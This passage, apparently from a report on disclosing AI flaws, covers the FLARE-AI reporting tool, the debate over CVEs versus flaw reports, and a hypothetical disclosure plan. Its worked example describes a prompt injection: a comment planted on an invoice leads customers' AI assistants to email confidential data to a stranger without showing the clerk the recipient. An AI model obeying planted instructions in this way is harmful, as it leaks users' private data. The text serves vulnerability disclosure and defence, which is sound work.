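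Longpre and others proposed a wider definition for AI flaw reports in 2025. They defined a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy. This echoes the CVE rules, but the policy can concern safety or other undesirable effects as well as security. Under this definition, a leak could be a reportable flaw even while the parties disagreed about which product was defective.

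*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommended that coordination centres tag each such report and send it to subscribers, so that Meta, for example, could receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model. It also recommended giving researchers standard templates and "safe harbour", meaning legal protection for testing in good faith.

FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026, puts much of this into practice. Researchers can send a report without first classifying the flaw as a "model vulnerability" or an "integration risk". The form has up to 30 fields, of which only six are required. Two of its opening questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The tool produces a machine-readable report, which the researcher can keep or send to several developers, coordination centres and databases at once.

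When the paper appeared, the public version of the tool was only a demonstration, though several organisations had committed to receive reports through it. CERT, MITRE and the AI platform Hugging Face had worked on the project, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had contributed to its design. Longpre and colleagues left two questions for later work: whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes, and how to handle flaws that spread through a chain of suppliers. Leaks through MCP tools are similar to these supply-chain flaws.

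The objections to a separate category are serious:

- **Volume.** Some participants in the CVE Program's forum had seen the number of reports rise tenfold or more because of AI tools. A form that sends one report to many recipients could make this worse, especially if each of them has to check it separately.
- **Secrecy.** More recipients means more chances for an unfixed flaw to leak. FLARE-AI reduces this danger by not storing reports centrally, but it can't control what the recipients do.
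- **Diversion.** A vendor could move an inconvenient vulnerability into the new category and avoid issuing a CVE. Neither the wider definition nor the form would prevent this.
- **Usefulness to defenders.** Without an affected version or a patch, a scanner has little to act on. A list of hundreds of model failures might interest researchers without telling a company what to change.

A catalogue can also put a flaw in several categories instead of just one. A leak, for example, can be both a supply-chain problem and a permissions problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a public catalogue of 487 records, which include private disclosures and research demonstrations as well as real incidents. Of the 451 records with risk codes from the security group OWASP, 350 have more than one.

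Flaw reports look more useful as a common intake format than as an alternative to CVEs. They can give every party the same facts before anyone agrees on how to classify the leak. When those facts show that a product's control failed, a CVE is still the better way to reach the people who have to install the fix.

### Reporting the invoice leak

If a researcher using test accounts and a copy of the invoice server finds the Larkfield leak before any criminal does, a sensible way to disclose it would be as follows.

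1. Record the host, its version, the model, the server and every setting that differs from the default. Save what each approval screen displayed, and count how many attempts succeeded.
2. Send the main report to the host's vendor. It should explain that a stranger can obtain a customer's confidential email, and that the assistant sent the message without showing the clerk the recipient.
3. Tell the timber supplier that anyone who can comment on an invoice can plant instructions for its customers' assistants. If another company made the model, send it the test results as well.
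4. Tell each company who else has the report, and propose one publication date for all of them. If they start referring the researcher to one another, ask CERT/CC to coordinate.
5. Ask the host's vendor for a CVE. If it refuses, use the CVE Program's dispute process while the flaw is private.
6. If the vendor calls the leak a documented integration risk, ask which page documented it, what the default setting was, and whether it objects to publication.
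7. Publish the protective settings with the findings, such as required approval for outgoing email, but not the wording of the comment.

The order changes if someone has already stolen email this way. Larkfield's administrator should disconnect the server, preserve the logs and tell the host's vendor the same day. If the Cyber Resilience Act covers the assistant and the theft meets the Act's test for an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, the vendor then has 24 hours to send an early warning. Larkfield can also notify a CSIRT itself, which must pass the report to the manufacturer without undue delay.
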